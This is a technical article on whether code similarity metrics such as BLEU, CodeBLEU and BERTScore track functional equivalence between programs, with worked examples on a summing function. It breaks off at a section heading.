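# Code similarity metrics as measures of functional equivalence between programs

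## What functional equivalence is and how it is checked

A code similarity metric scores how alike two programs are. Usually one is a trusted reference solution and the other is a candidate, often written by a language model. Researchers first used BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR to compare machine translations and summaries with human-written text. They later applied these metrics to code and developed code-specific ones such as CodeBLEU. These reference-based metrics are easy to use because neither program has to run and nobody has to write test cases. They are also common. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) counted 93 publications from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in an evaluation.

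People who see a high similarity score tend to conclude that the candidate program does the same thing as the reference. Judging whether that conclusion is justified requires a definition of "the same thing" and a way to check it independently of the score.

### The definition and its domain

Two programs are functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in that set. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, write this as

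p ≡ q on I if and only if p(s) = q(s) for every s in I,

where I is the set of admissible inputs. Running forever counts as a result here, so on each input either both programs stop with equal outputs or neither stops.

Take two Python functions:

```python
def f(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        total += i
    return total

def g(n):
    return n * (n - 1) // 2
```

The first function, f, adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 in a loop, and the second, g, uses the closed formula for the same sum. For n = 5, both return 10. They agree for every n of 0 or more, which a short induction proves. Both return 0 at n = 0, and going from n to n + 1 raises both results by n, since the loop adds n to its total and the formula goes from n(n − 1)/2 to n(n + 1)/2. They disagree at n = −1, where f returns 0 because Python's `range(-1)` is empty, and g returns (−1)(−2)//2 = 1. The functions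 are equivalent on the non-negative integers but not on all integers, so a claim that they are equivalent must specify the domain.

The same condition applies to compilers. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) compiled a summing loop of this kind with Clang, which replaced the loop with a check that the value is positive and arithmetic that simplifies to v(v − 1)/2. Equivalence also depends on integer size. Python integers grow as needed, but in 32-bit signed arithmetic the product n(n − 1) overflows from n = 46,342 onwards, although the sum itself still fits at that point. A direct translation of g into C would therefore fail on some inputs that a translation of f handles.

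Researchers must also choose what counts as an output. For *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) collected 2,400 program pairs in four languages and had to define equivalence separately for different kinds of pair. They ignore rounding errors in graphics-processor code, compare only the registers named as outputs in assembly code, and compare programming-contest solutions only on inputs that the problem description allows.

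Definitions also differ in how they treat termination. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) uses *partial equivalence*, which requires equal outputs only where both functions terminate. Taken literally, this makes a function that never terminates partially equivalent to every function. In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) require agreement wherever the old version terminates. They also define a weaker *conditional equivalence* for software updates, which requires agreement only where the old version already behaved properly. A bug fix can satisfy conditional equivalence but never full equivalence, because full equivalence would require the new version to keep the bug.

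### Why no procedure decides every pair

No procedure can always finish and correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. If one existed, it could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program a and input i, we could write a function t(n) that runs a on i, discards the result, and then returns n(n − 1)//2. If a halts on i, t is equivalent to g; otherwise t never returns, so it is not equivalent to g. Running the procedure on t and g would therefore reveal whether a halts on i, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program and input. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

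A similarity metric always finishes and returns a number, so a rule such as "a score above 0.8 means equivalent" gives an answer for every pair of programs. Because functional equivalence is undecidable, the rule gets at least one pair wrong, whatever the metric or cut-off.

The theorem covers all programs, including ones like t that nobody would write for a practical purpose, and it does not limit how often a procedure can be right about the pairs that people actually compare. A checker may also decline to answer. Equivalence tools of the kind that *PASDA* (2023) describes return "equivalent", "non-equivalent" or "unknown". If the domain is finite and both programs always stop, running both on every input determines whether they are equivalent.

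In a recent experiment, Wang and colleagues gave five language models 200 equivalent pairs of programs, written in two small languages with unfamiliar syntax, and asked for proofs that software could check. The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% after the models could use its feedback to revise them; the two strongest models exceeded 97%. Every pair was equivalent, so the experiment does not measure how often a model wrongly calls two programs equivalent. Still, undecidability alone cannot show that a metric fails on ordinary code. Showing that requires testing the metric on pairs labeled as equivalent or not.

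### Tests, fuzzing and proof

Labels usually come from a **test suite**. A researcher runs the candidate on a fixed list of inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A mismatch on any input in the domain proves non-equivalence. If all the outputs match, the programs are known to agree only on the listed inputs, as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out. These lists can be short. HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of Python problems, average 7.7 and 3 tests per problem, respectively.

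Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often non-equivalent programs pass such suites. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up existing programs and ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of 3,538 usable rewrites, 933 gave a different output from the original at least once. Yet 202 of these (about 22%) passed the benchmarks' own tests. More tests did not help by themselves, since the tests for APPS, a set of harder problems with 21.2 tests each, missed a slightly larger share than those for the other two benchmarks. The models are old now (GPT-4o performed best), but that matters little for a finding about test suites.

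The method they used to catch these cases is **differential fuzzing**: a program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, runs both programs on each, and compares the outputs. Nobody has to supply expected answers, because the reference provides them. In *DIFUZZI* (2026), Dristi and Dwyer automated the whole process. A language model writes a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs, the tool checks the generator, and the fuzzer then favours inputs that reach new branches of either program. By default it stops at 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. The result is a functional similarity score,

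sim(R, C) = (number of inputs on which R and C have the same outcome) / (number of inputs tried),

where R is the reference, C is the candidate, and two failures count as the same outcome.

Fuzzing can also miss differences. On pairs that the benchmarks' test suites had shown to be non-equivalent, DIFUZZI caught every mutant (a program made by one small automatic edit) but only 92% of the independently written candidates. It compares return values and printed output, so it would not notice if a candidate also deleted a file. The rarer a difference is, the more likely fuzzing is to miss it. If two programs differ on a fraction ε of the inputs a generator produces, then k independent inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − ε)^k. For k = 1,000, that is about 0.004% when ε is one in a hundred and 37% when ε is one in a thousand. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code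 Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) relies on exponential guarantees of this sort when it substitutes agreement on generated tests for equivalence.

The choice of input generator can also decide the result. If the generator draws n from 0 to 1,000, f and g always agree and the score is 1. If it draws n uniformly from −1,000 to 1,000, they agree on 1,001 of the 2,001 values and the score is 0.50. DIFUZZI treats an input as valid if the reference returns normally within the time limit. Because f returns normally at −1, this rule accepts −1 as valid, and a person would have to specify that negative numbers are out of bounds.

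**Proof** covers inputs that nobody ran, but it works only on restricted kinds of program. Alive2, a checker for the LLVM compiler framework to which Clang belongs, translates two versions of a function into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for an input on which they differ. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its limits. Alive2 unrolls loops only to a fixed depth, so with a depth of eight it would leave f unchecked for any n above 8. It also handles only one number width at a time, and the solver can run out of time on complicated formulas. The paper's own tool uses a language model to write the difficult parts of a proof for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The tool proved all 74 valid compiler transformations it was tested on and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones.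 These were short fragments of compiler code, with loops only of a limited form.

A proof also covers only what its definitions include. The guarantee that Charalambous and colleagues prove does not cover updates that make a function run forever where it used to finish. Within its scope, their checker found nine pairs that EqBench, a benchmark for equivalence checking, had wrongly marked as equivalent. Some of the apparent errors in a study of metrics may therefore be errors in the labels.

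### Four types of clone

Software engineers call programs that resemble each other code clones. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) uses the standard four types of clone. The examples below all start from f.

| Type | What may differ | Line in f | Line in the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments | `total += i` | `total += i  # running sum` |
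| 2 | Also names, literal values and types | `total += i` | `acc += k` |
| 3 | Also whole statements, added, removed or changed | `total += i` | `total += i; unused = 0` |
| 4 | Syntax, control flow and data flow, with identical behaviour | the whole loop | `return n * (n - 1) // 2` |

Only type 4 requires identical behaviour by definition, while types 2 and 3 are defined by similarity of text. Type 2 permits changes to literal values, so changing `total = 0` to `total = 1` still produces a type-2 clone, even though every answer is then wrong by one. A clone detector that correctly finds type-2 and type-3 clones may therefore measure equivalence poorly.

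### Equivalence, correctness and partial similarity

*Equivalence to a reference* differs from *correctness*, which means meeting a specification. Suppose the specification reads "for n of 0 or more, return the sum of the numbers below n". Then f and g are both correct, but they are not equivalent on all integers because they differ at −1, which the specification does not cover. If the reference has a bug, a candidate equivalent to it has the same bug and is incorrect. Benchmarks mix the two ideas. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) describes some that judge correctness by running tests and others that judge it by closeness to a reference solution. CONCODE, a set of 2,000 Java tasks, has no tests, and evaluators report an average BLEU score for it.

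*Partial functional similarity* is a matter of degree. The sim score above is one measure of it, and the test pass rate, the share of a task's tests that a candidate passes, is another. Partial scores are useful for debugging, since a program that fails one test in a hundred is probably closer to finished than one that fails them all. But a candidate that scores 0.99 is still not equivalent to its reference, and it may differ on the most important input.

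### What a metric would have to do

The score of a metric that tracks functional equivalence must stay high after function-preserving edits, which change a program's text but not its outputs, and drop after function-altering edits, which change the outputs. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a metric can meet the first by giving every pair a 1 and the second by giving a 0 to every pair whose texts aren't identical.

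Maveli and colleagues built their benchmark, SeqCoBench, from edits of both kinds. Their function-preserving edits rename variables, insert code that has no effect, swap the two sides of a comparison (`a > b` becomes `b < a`), or turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Most of their function-altering edits replace a single operator or truth value, such as `+` with `-`. In f, that one-character change gives `total -= i`, which makes the result wrong for every input from 0 to 999 except 0 and 1. The size of an edit does not predict its effect. Replacing `range(n)` with `range(1, n)` changes more of the text but leaves every output the same, because the dropped term is 0.

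Dristi and Dwyer's 2025 paper gives a clear example of how widely surface similarity (likeness as text and as syntax tree) and functional similarity can differ. The original function tests whether a string is a palindrome. Changing `!=` to `==` produces a version with a surface similarity of 0.99 and a functional similarity of 0. Rewriting the function as a one-line comparison with the reversed string gives a surface similarity of 0.48 and a functional similarity of 1. A metric that tracks surface similarity ranks the first version above the second, even though only the second behaves like the original.

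### How researchers score a metric

Researchers evaluate a metric by scoring many pairs of programs and correlating the scores with labels from tests, fuzzing or human judges, commonly using one of three correlation coefficients.

- **Kendall's τ** looks at every two candidates and asks whether the metric and the labels put them in the same order. Without ties it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons.
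- **Spearman's ρ** replaces the scores and the labels by their ranks and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks.
- The **point-biserial correlation** is for labels that are only pass or fail. It equals (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p)), where M₁ and M₀ are the mean scores of passing and failing candidates, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share that pass.

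Suppose a metric scores four candidate programs 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and their test pass rates are 1.0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The metric orders five of the six pairs correctly, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and Spearman's ρ is 0.8. It still ranks a program that passes 20% of its tests above one that passes 70%.

For τ and ρ, a value of 1 means that the scores and labels put the candidates in the same order. For the point-biserial coefficient, it means that all passing candidates share one score and all failing ones share a lower score. A value of 0 means that higher scores go with neither better nor worse labels on average, and a negative value means that higher scores tend to go with worse labels. Pass-or-fail labels produce many ties, which lowers the maximum value that rank coefficients can reach. If half the candidates pass and every score is different, a metric that separates the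 two groups perfectly reaches a ρ of only about 0.87.

All three coefficients depend on which pairs are in the sample. If the wrong candidates all look very different from the reference, a metric can correlate well with the labels without being tested on a small edit like `total -= i`.

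## What BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CodeBLEU compute

Most code similarity metrics are short formulas that can be computed by hand for a function as small as the summing function f. *Lexical-overlap metrics* (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, chrF and CrystalBLEU) count the characters or tokens (individual names, numbers, brackets and operators) that two programs share. *Structure-matching metrics*, such as CodeBLEU, also compare the programs' grammatical structure or how values pass between their variables.

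The reference throughout is f, which splits into 22 tokens:

```
def f ( n ) : total = 0 for i in range ( n ) : total += i return total
```

One candidate is the mutant that has `-=` in place of `+=`. For every n above 1 it returns the right number with the wrong sign. The other candidate is the closed form, which has 16 tokens:

```
def f ( n ) : return n * ( n - 1 ) // 2
```

This is the earlier function g, which is equivalent to f for every n ≥ 0. It is named f here so that a different name does not lower its scores. A metric that tracks functional equivalence on the non-negative integers would have to score the closed form higher than the mutant.

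### BLEU

In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. Developers were changing their systems daily, but a human evaluation could take weeks or months.

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4 it computes a precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

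pₙ = (candidate n-grams that match the reference, after clipping) / (all candidate n-grams).

Clipping limits the matches of an n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the candidate translation is the word "the" repeated seven times. The reference, "The cat is on the mat", contains the word twice, so clipping lowers the unigram precision p₁ from 7/7 to 2/7.

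Precision alone would favour very short candidates, since a two-word fragment of the reference has a precision of 1. BLEU therefore multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

Here c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. The two candidates for f have these precisions:

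| n | Mutant | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21/22 | 10/16 |
| 2 | 19/21 | 6/15 |
| 3 | 17/20 | 4/14 |
| 4 | 15/19 | 3/13 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.69 |
| **BLEU** | **0.87** | **0.25** |

The mutant's one wrong token changes one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, and all its other n-grams match. Most of the closed form's n-grams don't match, and its score falls by a further 31% because it is shorter than the loop.

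The closed form's three matching 4-grams, `def f ( n`, `f ( n )` and `( n ) :`, and its four matching trigrams all come from the function's signature. Any function named f with one argument n would have the same seven matches, whatever it returned. If the closed form were still named g, it would match only one 4-gram and its BLEU score would fall to 0.14, although a function's name has no effect on its results.

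Scores also depend on how the evaluator splits the text into tokens. If it splits only at spaces, `f(n):` and `range(n):` each become one token, and f, typed with normal spacing, has 14 tokens instead of 22. The mutant then scores 0.78. The closed form shares no run of three tokens with the reference, so p₃ is 0, which makes the geometric mean, and therefore BLEU, 0. Many implementations avoid such zeros by *smoothing*, which replaces a zero count with a small positive number, and different smoothing methods give different scores for the same pair.

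Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test corpus, not single sentences. BLEU adds up the matches over all the sentences before dividing, and they say that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgments. A good translation may be worded differently from the references, but over many sentences, with references by several translators, these differences affect all systems about equally and cancel out when systems are compared. Absolute scores meant little even in the original tests, where a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two on the same 500 sentences.

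Functional equivalence concerns a single pair of programs, so there is nothing to average over. Code benchmarks also often supply only one reference solution per problem. Adding references helps only with solutions that someone thought to include. If the closed form is added as a second reference, it scores 1, but a third way of computing the sum could still score low.

### ROUGE, METEOR and chrF

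BLEU divides by the length of the candidate, whereas Chin-Yew Lin's ROUGE measures divide mainly by the length of the reference, because they are meant to penalize summaries that leave something out. *ROUGE* (2004) introduces four measures, which count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written summaries. Code evaluations mostly use ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L.

ROUGE-N is n-gram recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. For single tokens, it is 21/22 (0.95) for the mutant and 10/22 (0.45) for the closed form. For bigrams, it is 19/21 (0.90) for the mutant and 6/21 (0.29) for the closed form.

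ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of tokens that appear in both programs in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the candidate's length gives a precision P, and dividing it by the reference's length gives a recall R. The usual score for code is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The mutant's LCS has 21 tokens, so P, R and F1 are all 21/22, or 0.95. The closed form's LCS has nine tokens, `def f ( n ) :` followed by `( n )`, which gives P = 9/16, R = 9/22 and F1 = 0.47. The last three match only because the formula and the call to `range` both put n in brackets.

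Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to fix several weaknesses of BLEU. They objected that it has no direct measure of recall and that its geometric mean falls to zero whenever one precision is zero, which can make scores for single sentences meaningless. METEOR pairs individual words instead. Each word in the candidate pairs with at most one word in the reference, and among the largest possible pairings METEOR takes the one whose connecting lines cross least. It then combines precision and recall with most of the weight on recall,

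Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P),

and reduces the result according to how scattered the matches are:

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³).

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The mutant has 21 matches in two chunks, one on each side of the changed operator. Its penalty is about 0.0004, and its score is 0.95. The closed form has 10 matches in four chunks: the signature, `return`, `( n`, and the closing bracket. Its Fmean is 0.47, its penalty is 0.032, and its score is 0.45.

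Those figures use exact matches only. By default, METEOR then pairs leftover words that have the same stem, followed by words listed as synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database of English. It finds stems with the Porter stemmer, which removes English suffixes according to a set of rules, so it pairs `sorted` with `sort`. In Python, `sorted(x)` returns a new list, whereas `x.sort()` reorders the existing list and returns nothing, and confusing the two is a common bug.

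The synonym step is also poorly suited to code. Renaming `total` to `sum` doesn't lower the score, because WordNet lists the two words as synonyms, but renaming it to `acc` does. WordNet also lists "i", as a Roman numeral, as a synonym of "1". If a candidate has `total += 1` where the reference has `total += i`, METEOR can therefore match every token and give a score of almost 1, even though the candidate returns n instead of the sum. Operators have no stems or synonyms, so the stemming and synonym steps have no effect on `+=` and `-=`.

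Denkowski and Lavie (2011) describe a later version of METEOR that adds paraphrase matching and treats content words differently from function words such as "the". Both additions rely on properties of natural language. Two evaluations that report "METEOR" may have used versions with different formulas.

Even for translation, METEOR's scores correlated with human judgments much more strongly for whole systems than for single sentences. On the Chinese data, the system-level correlation was 0.964, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. METEOR's average sentence-level correlation was 0.331 on the Chinese data and 0.347 on the Arabic data.

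The metric chrF, also from machine translation, compares runs of characters instead of words. It averages precision and recall over runs of one to six characters, usually ignoring spaces, and combines the averages:

chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

The usual choice of β = 2 gives recall more weight. Matching characters gives partial credit for related word forms, which helps in languages with many word endings, and for related names in code, such as `total` and `total_sum`. Character matching also needs no tokenizer, so the problem with `f(n):` does not arise. But an operator is only one or two characters long. Changing `+=` to `-=` alters one of the 49 characters in f, and the mutant scores 0.92. The closed form scores 0.23, and many of its matches are fragments of the word `return`.

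| Metric | Mutant (wrong for n above 1) | Closed form (equivalent for n of 0 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| METEOR, exact matches | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| chrF | 0.92 | 0.23 |

All of the metrics score the mutant much higher than the closed form, so no cut-off can accept the closed form and reject the mutant.

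### CrystalBLEU

Programs in the same language share many n-grams even when they do different things. Almost every Python function contains `) :`, for example, which raises the BLEU score between unrelated functions. CrystalBLEU finds the k most frequent n-grams in a large collection of code, deletes them from both the candidate and the reference, and computes BLEU on what remains. Its designers tested whether its scores separate solutions to the same problem from unrelated programs.

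On the running example, deleting frequent n-grams widens the gap between the mutant and the closed form in the wrong direction. Suppose the list of frequent n-grams is long enough to include the three 4-grams from the signature. It must then also include their parts, because a part of an n-gram occurs at least as often as the whole. After the deletion, the mutant's precisions are 11/12, 11/13, 11/14 and 11/15, and its score is 0.82. The closed form has no matching bigram left, because the bigrams it shared with the reference were boilerplate, which CrystalBLEU is designed to ignore. Its score without smoothing is therefore 0.

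The CrystalBLEU score for a given pair of programs depends on k and on the collection that supplies the n-gram counts. At k = 0, CrystalBLEU is the same as BLEU. As k grows, it deletes n-grams such as `for i in range`, which are common but affect what a program computes.

### The four parts of CodeBLEU

In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) argue that BLEU can favour candidates with serious logical errors. They also object to the alternatives, because exact match rejects correct programs whose text differs from the reference, and running the programs requires compilers and computing resources for each language. Their results show that BLEU can be uninformative when the correct change is small. On a bug-fixing task, a system that produced exactly the right fix in only 3% of cases still had a BLEU score of 90.35 out of 100, because the buggy function it started from already resembled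 the fixed one.

CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df.

**Keyword-weighted BLEU** compares only single tokens and gives the language's reserved words, such as `for` and `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. Every keyword in the mutant matches, so this part is 37/38, or 0.97.

**The syntax-tree match** compares abstract syntax trees, which show how a program divides into grammatical units. For example, f contains a loop whose body contains an assignment. The score is the fraction of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. Ren and colleagues omit the leaves, which hold the names, because they consider naming unimportant.

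**The data-flow match** compares lists of dependencies, each recording which variables a value comes from. The metric replaces variable names with placeholders in order of appearance (`var_0`, `var_1`, ...), then computes the share of the reference's entries that the candidate also has.

Two examples in the paper show what the tree and data-flow parts add. In the first, the candidate differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. BLEU is 75.71, but the tree and data-flow parts are both 100, which brings CodeBLEU to 88.04 (the text gives these figures; a caption gives lower ones). In the second, a function that should return the mean of an array returns the wrong variable. BLEU is 95.47 and the tree match is 100, but the data flow differs because the returned value has a different source.

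That second example shows only that the data-flow part can detect a wrong variable, and the effect on the score can be small. If f returned `i` instead of `total`, one of its nine data-flow entries would fail to match. With equal weights, that would lower this part's contribution to CodeBLEU by less than 0.03, even though the function would be wrong for most inputs.

### How CodeBLEU treats a changed operator

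Ren and colleagues say that the data-flow match measures "logic correctness". Whether changing `+=` to `-=` affects the data-flow match or the tree match depends on what the trees and lists contain, which Microsoft's published code for the metric shows.

For the tree match, Microsoft's code parses both programs with Tree-sitter, a widely used parsing library, writes every subtree out as a string, and looks for each of the reference's strings among the candidate's. Tree-sitter distinguishes *named* nodes, such as an assignment or an identifier, from *anonymous* ones, such as commas and brackets. The printed form leaves out the anonymous nodes. According to *Creating parsers*, a guide to writing Tree-sitter grammars, it does not show tokens that the grammar defines as plain strings. Python's operators are tokens of this kind, so `total += i` and `total -= i` both become

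```
(augmented_assignment left: (identifier) right: (identifier))
```

All 13 subtrees of f therefore occur in the mutant, so the tree match is 1. The paper's method gives the same result because it drops leaves, and an operator token is a leaf.

The data-flow part does not change either. Microsoft's Python extractor records that the new value of `total` is computed from `i`, but not which operation computes it. It handles `+=` exactly like `=`, so it does not record that the new total depends on the old one. Replacing `total += i` with `total = i` therefore leaves all nine entries intact, although f then returns the last number instead of the sum.

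Half of CodeBLEU's default weight thus goes to two parts that give the mutant a full score. Some operator changes alter the tree because the grammar has separate named nodes for them. Python's `True` and `False` are also named nodes, so swapping them lowers the tree match. But changing an arithmetic or comparison operator, which programmers often get wrong, leaves the tree the same. For example, changing the condition `a > b` to `b < a` preserves its meaning, while changing it to `a < b` reverses it, but neither edit affects the tree or data-flow part. The keyword-weighted part also scores both versions equally, since it counts only single tokens and both contain the same ones. Only ordinary BLEU, which also counts longer n-grams, scores them differently, and it gives the wrong version a higher score because that version changes one token instead of three.

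The table below gives each part's score for five edits of f. The keyword-weighted column follows the formula in the paper, and the tree and data-flow columns follow Microsoft's code, assuming the functions keep their line breaks. "Rename" changes `total` to `acc` and `i` to `k`. "Unused line" adds `unused = 0` inside the loop. "Loop rewrite" sets `i` to 0, then loops with `while i < n:` and adds 1 to `i` on each pass.

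| Edit | Equivalent to f? | BLEU | Keyword-weighted | Tree | Data flow | CodeBLEU, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator swap | No | 0.87 | 0.97 | 13/13 | 9/9 | 0.96 |
| Rename | Yes | 0.50 | 0.87 | 13/13 | 9/9 | 0.84 |
| Unused line | Yes | 0.82 | 0.93 | 8/13 | 9/9 | 0.84 |
| Loop rewrite | Yes | 0.45 | 0.68 | 6/13 | 6/9 | 0.56 |
| Closed form | Yes, for n of 0 or more | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1/13 | 2/9 | 0.27 |

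The only edit that breaks the function has the highest score. CodeBLEU does handle renaming better than BLEU, as its designers intended. Renaming lowers the BLEU score to 0.50 but the CodeBLEU score only to 0.84.

An unused line doesn't change what the program does, but it substantially lowers CodeBLEU's syntax-tree score. The matching code compares whole subtrees, so an extra statement in the loop's body stops five of the 13 from matching: the loop's body, the loop, the function's body, the function and the complete program.

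The loop rewrite changes all four parts of the score, but some of the change in the data-flow part is an artefact of how the extractor numbers variables. In both versions, `total` takes its value from `i`. The extractor also treats `range` as a variable in the `for` version, which shifts the numbering, so `i` becomes `var_4` there but `var_3` in the `while` version. The entries for the same dependency therefore do not match.

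Using a different algorithm lowers every component of the CodeBLEU score, because no component represents what the program computes. The closed form shares only one subtree with f, the parameter list. Its two matching data-flow entries record only that n is an argument and that the function uses it.

The choice of weights does not change which candidates score highest and lowest. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which produced scores closer to programmers' ratings than equal weights did. These weights favor the two parts that ignore the operator. With them, the mutant's score rises to 0.98 and the closed form's falls to 0.20.

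### Details of the implementation

CodeBLEU scores depend on implementation details that the formula does not show. Microsoft's main script defaults to equal weights instead of the recommended ones and separates tokens only at spaces. The CodeBLEU package documented on Hugging Face also splits at spaces by default. Its example puts spaces around every bracket and comma, unlike the code programmers write. Readers cannot reproduce a CodeBLEU score unless the paper reports the weights and tokenizer used.

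Microsoft's CodeBLEU implementation removes comments before it compares trees and data flows, and it applies Java's comment rules to every language. In Java, `//` starts a comment, but in Python it means floor division, so the `// 2` at the end of the closed form is removed before the comparison. A candidate that omits the division by 2 would get the same tree and data-flow scores as the correct formula.

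The data-flow score can also be zero for identical programs. If the reference has no dependencies between variables, as in a function that only returns the number 1, Microsoft's implementation returns 0 and prints a warning that suggests ignoring the score. If the zero is kept, an exact copy of such a function gets a CodeBLEU score of 0.75 with the default weights.

Finally, the score depends on which program is the reference, whereas functional equivalence is symmetric. The tree and data-flow parts divide the number of matches by the number of items in the reference. With the loop as the reference, the closed form matches 2 of 9 data-flow entries, which gives 0.22. Swapping the roles gives 2 of 3, or 0.67.

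### RUBY and tree edit distance

Other structure-matching metrics count the changes needed to turn one program into the other. *Does BLEU score work for code migration?*, by Tran and colleagues, introduced one called RUBY, which compares the most detailed representation that a tool can build for both programs. The first choice is a program dependence graph, which links each statement to the statements that supply its data or decide whether it runs. If the tool cannot build that graph, RUBY compares syntax trees, and if the code does not parse, it compares tokens. Two scores from the same evaluation may therefore be based on different representations. In each case, the score is one minus the ratio of the edit distance to a measure of the programs' size.

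TSED, short for tree similarity of edit distance, always compares syntax trees:

TSED = max(1 − Δ/N, 0),

where Δ is the lowest total cost of inserting, deleting and relabelling nodes to turn one tree into the other, and N is the number of nodes in the larger tree. Unlike CodeBLEU's tree match, it does not count an extra statement again at every level above it, so an unused line costs only the nodes in that line.

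Swapping an operator relabels at most one node. If each edit counts as 1, the mutant scores about 0.96 when the tree includes operators and 1 when it leaves them out. The closed form has 15 named nodes and the loop has 23, so turning one tree into the other takes at least eight insertions or deletions. The closed form's score on named nodes therefore cannot exceed 0.65.

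## What BERTScore, CodeBERTScore and COMET compute

BLEU gives no credit when a candidate writes `x ** 0.5` where the reference calls `sqrt`, because the tokens differ. Researchers designed *embedding-based metrics* to give credit in such cases. A neural network turns each program into vectors (lists of numbers), and the metric compares the vectors instead of the text. BERTScore and COMET come from machine translation, and CodeBERTScore adapts BERTScore to code.

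### Token embeddings and cosine similarity

A token's *embedding* is the vector that the network assigns to it. The networks behind these metrics are relatives of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They are trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the tokens around them. The resulting embeddings are contextual, meaning that each depends on the whole text, so the `n` in `def f(n)` and the `n` in `range(n)` have different vectors.

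The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |u| is the length of u. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at right angles have 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions have −1.

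Tokens that can appear in the same contexts tend to get similar vectors. This helps a metric recognise synonyms but is a drawback when checking equivalence. For example, both `+=` and `-=` can fill the gap in `total __ i`, so their vectors are likely to be close even though swapping them changes the result.

### BERTScore step by step

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, wanted a metric that recognises paraphrases. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which has the right meaning but fewer of the same words. BERTScore works as follows:

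1. The network encodes the reference and the candidate separately and produces one vector per token.
2. For each candidate token, the metric finds the highest cosine similarity with any reference token. The average of these values is the precision P.
3. For each reference token, it finds the highest similarity with any candidate token. The average is the recall R.
4. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of P and R.

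In BERTScore, several candidate tokens can match the same reference token, whereas METEOR uses each reference word at most once and BLEU clips repeated matches. Suppose a candidate for the summing function f contains the line `total += i` twice in the loop. It returns double the right answer, but precision stays high because every token in the extra line has a close counterpart in the reference, and recall stays high too.

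Token order affects the score only through the vectors. If each token had one fixed vector, `a - b` and `b - a` would score exactly 1. Zhang and colleagues tested how much contextual vectors help, using pairs of English sentences in which swapped words often change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a pair with the same meaning outscores a pair with different meanings, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. BERTScore reached 0.685 on these pairs, down from 0.761 on ordinary question pairs, while BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527. Contextual vectors carry some information about order, but BERTScore still ranked the wrong pair higher in about three of ten comparisons.

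BERTScore can also weight tokens by their *inverse document frequency* (idf):

idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w).

A token found in half the references gets a weight of 0.69, and one found in 1% of them gets 4.6. Zhang and colleagues found that the weights improved results only slightly and inconsistently for translation, but significantly for image captions. The weights are poorly suited to judging equivalence in code, because operators such as `+` and `<` occur in many programs and get low weights, whereas an unusual variable name gets a high weight although it has no effect on the output.

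### Why one changed operator barely lowers the score

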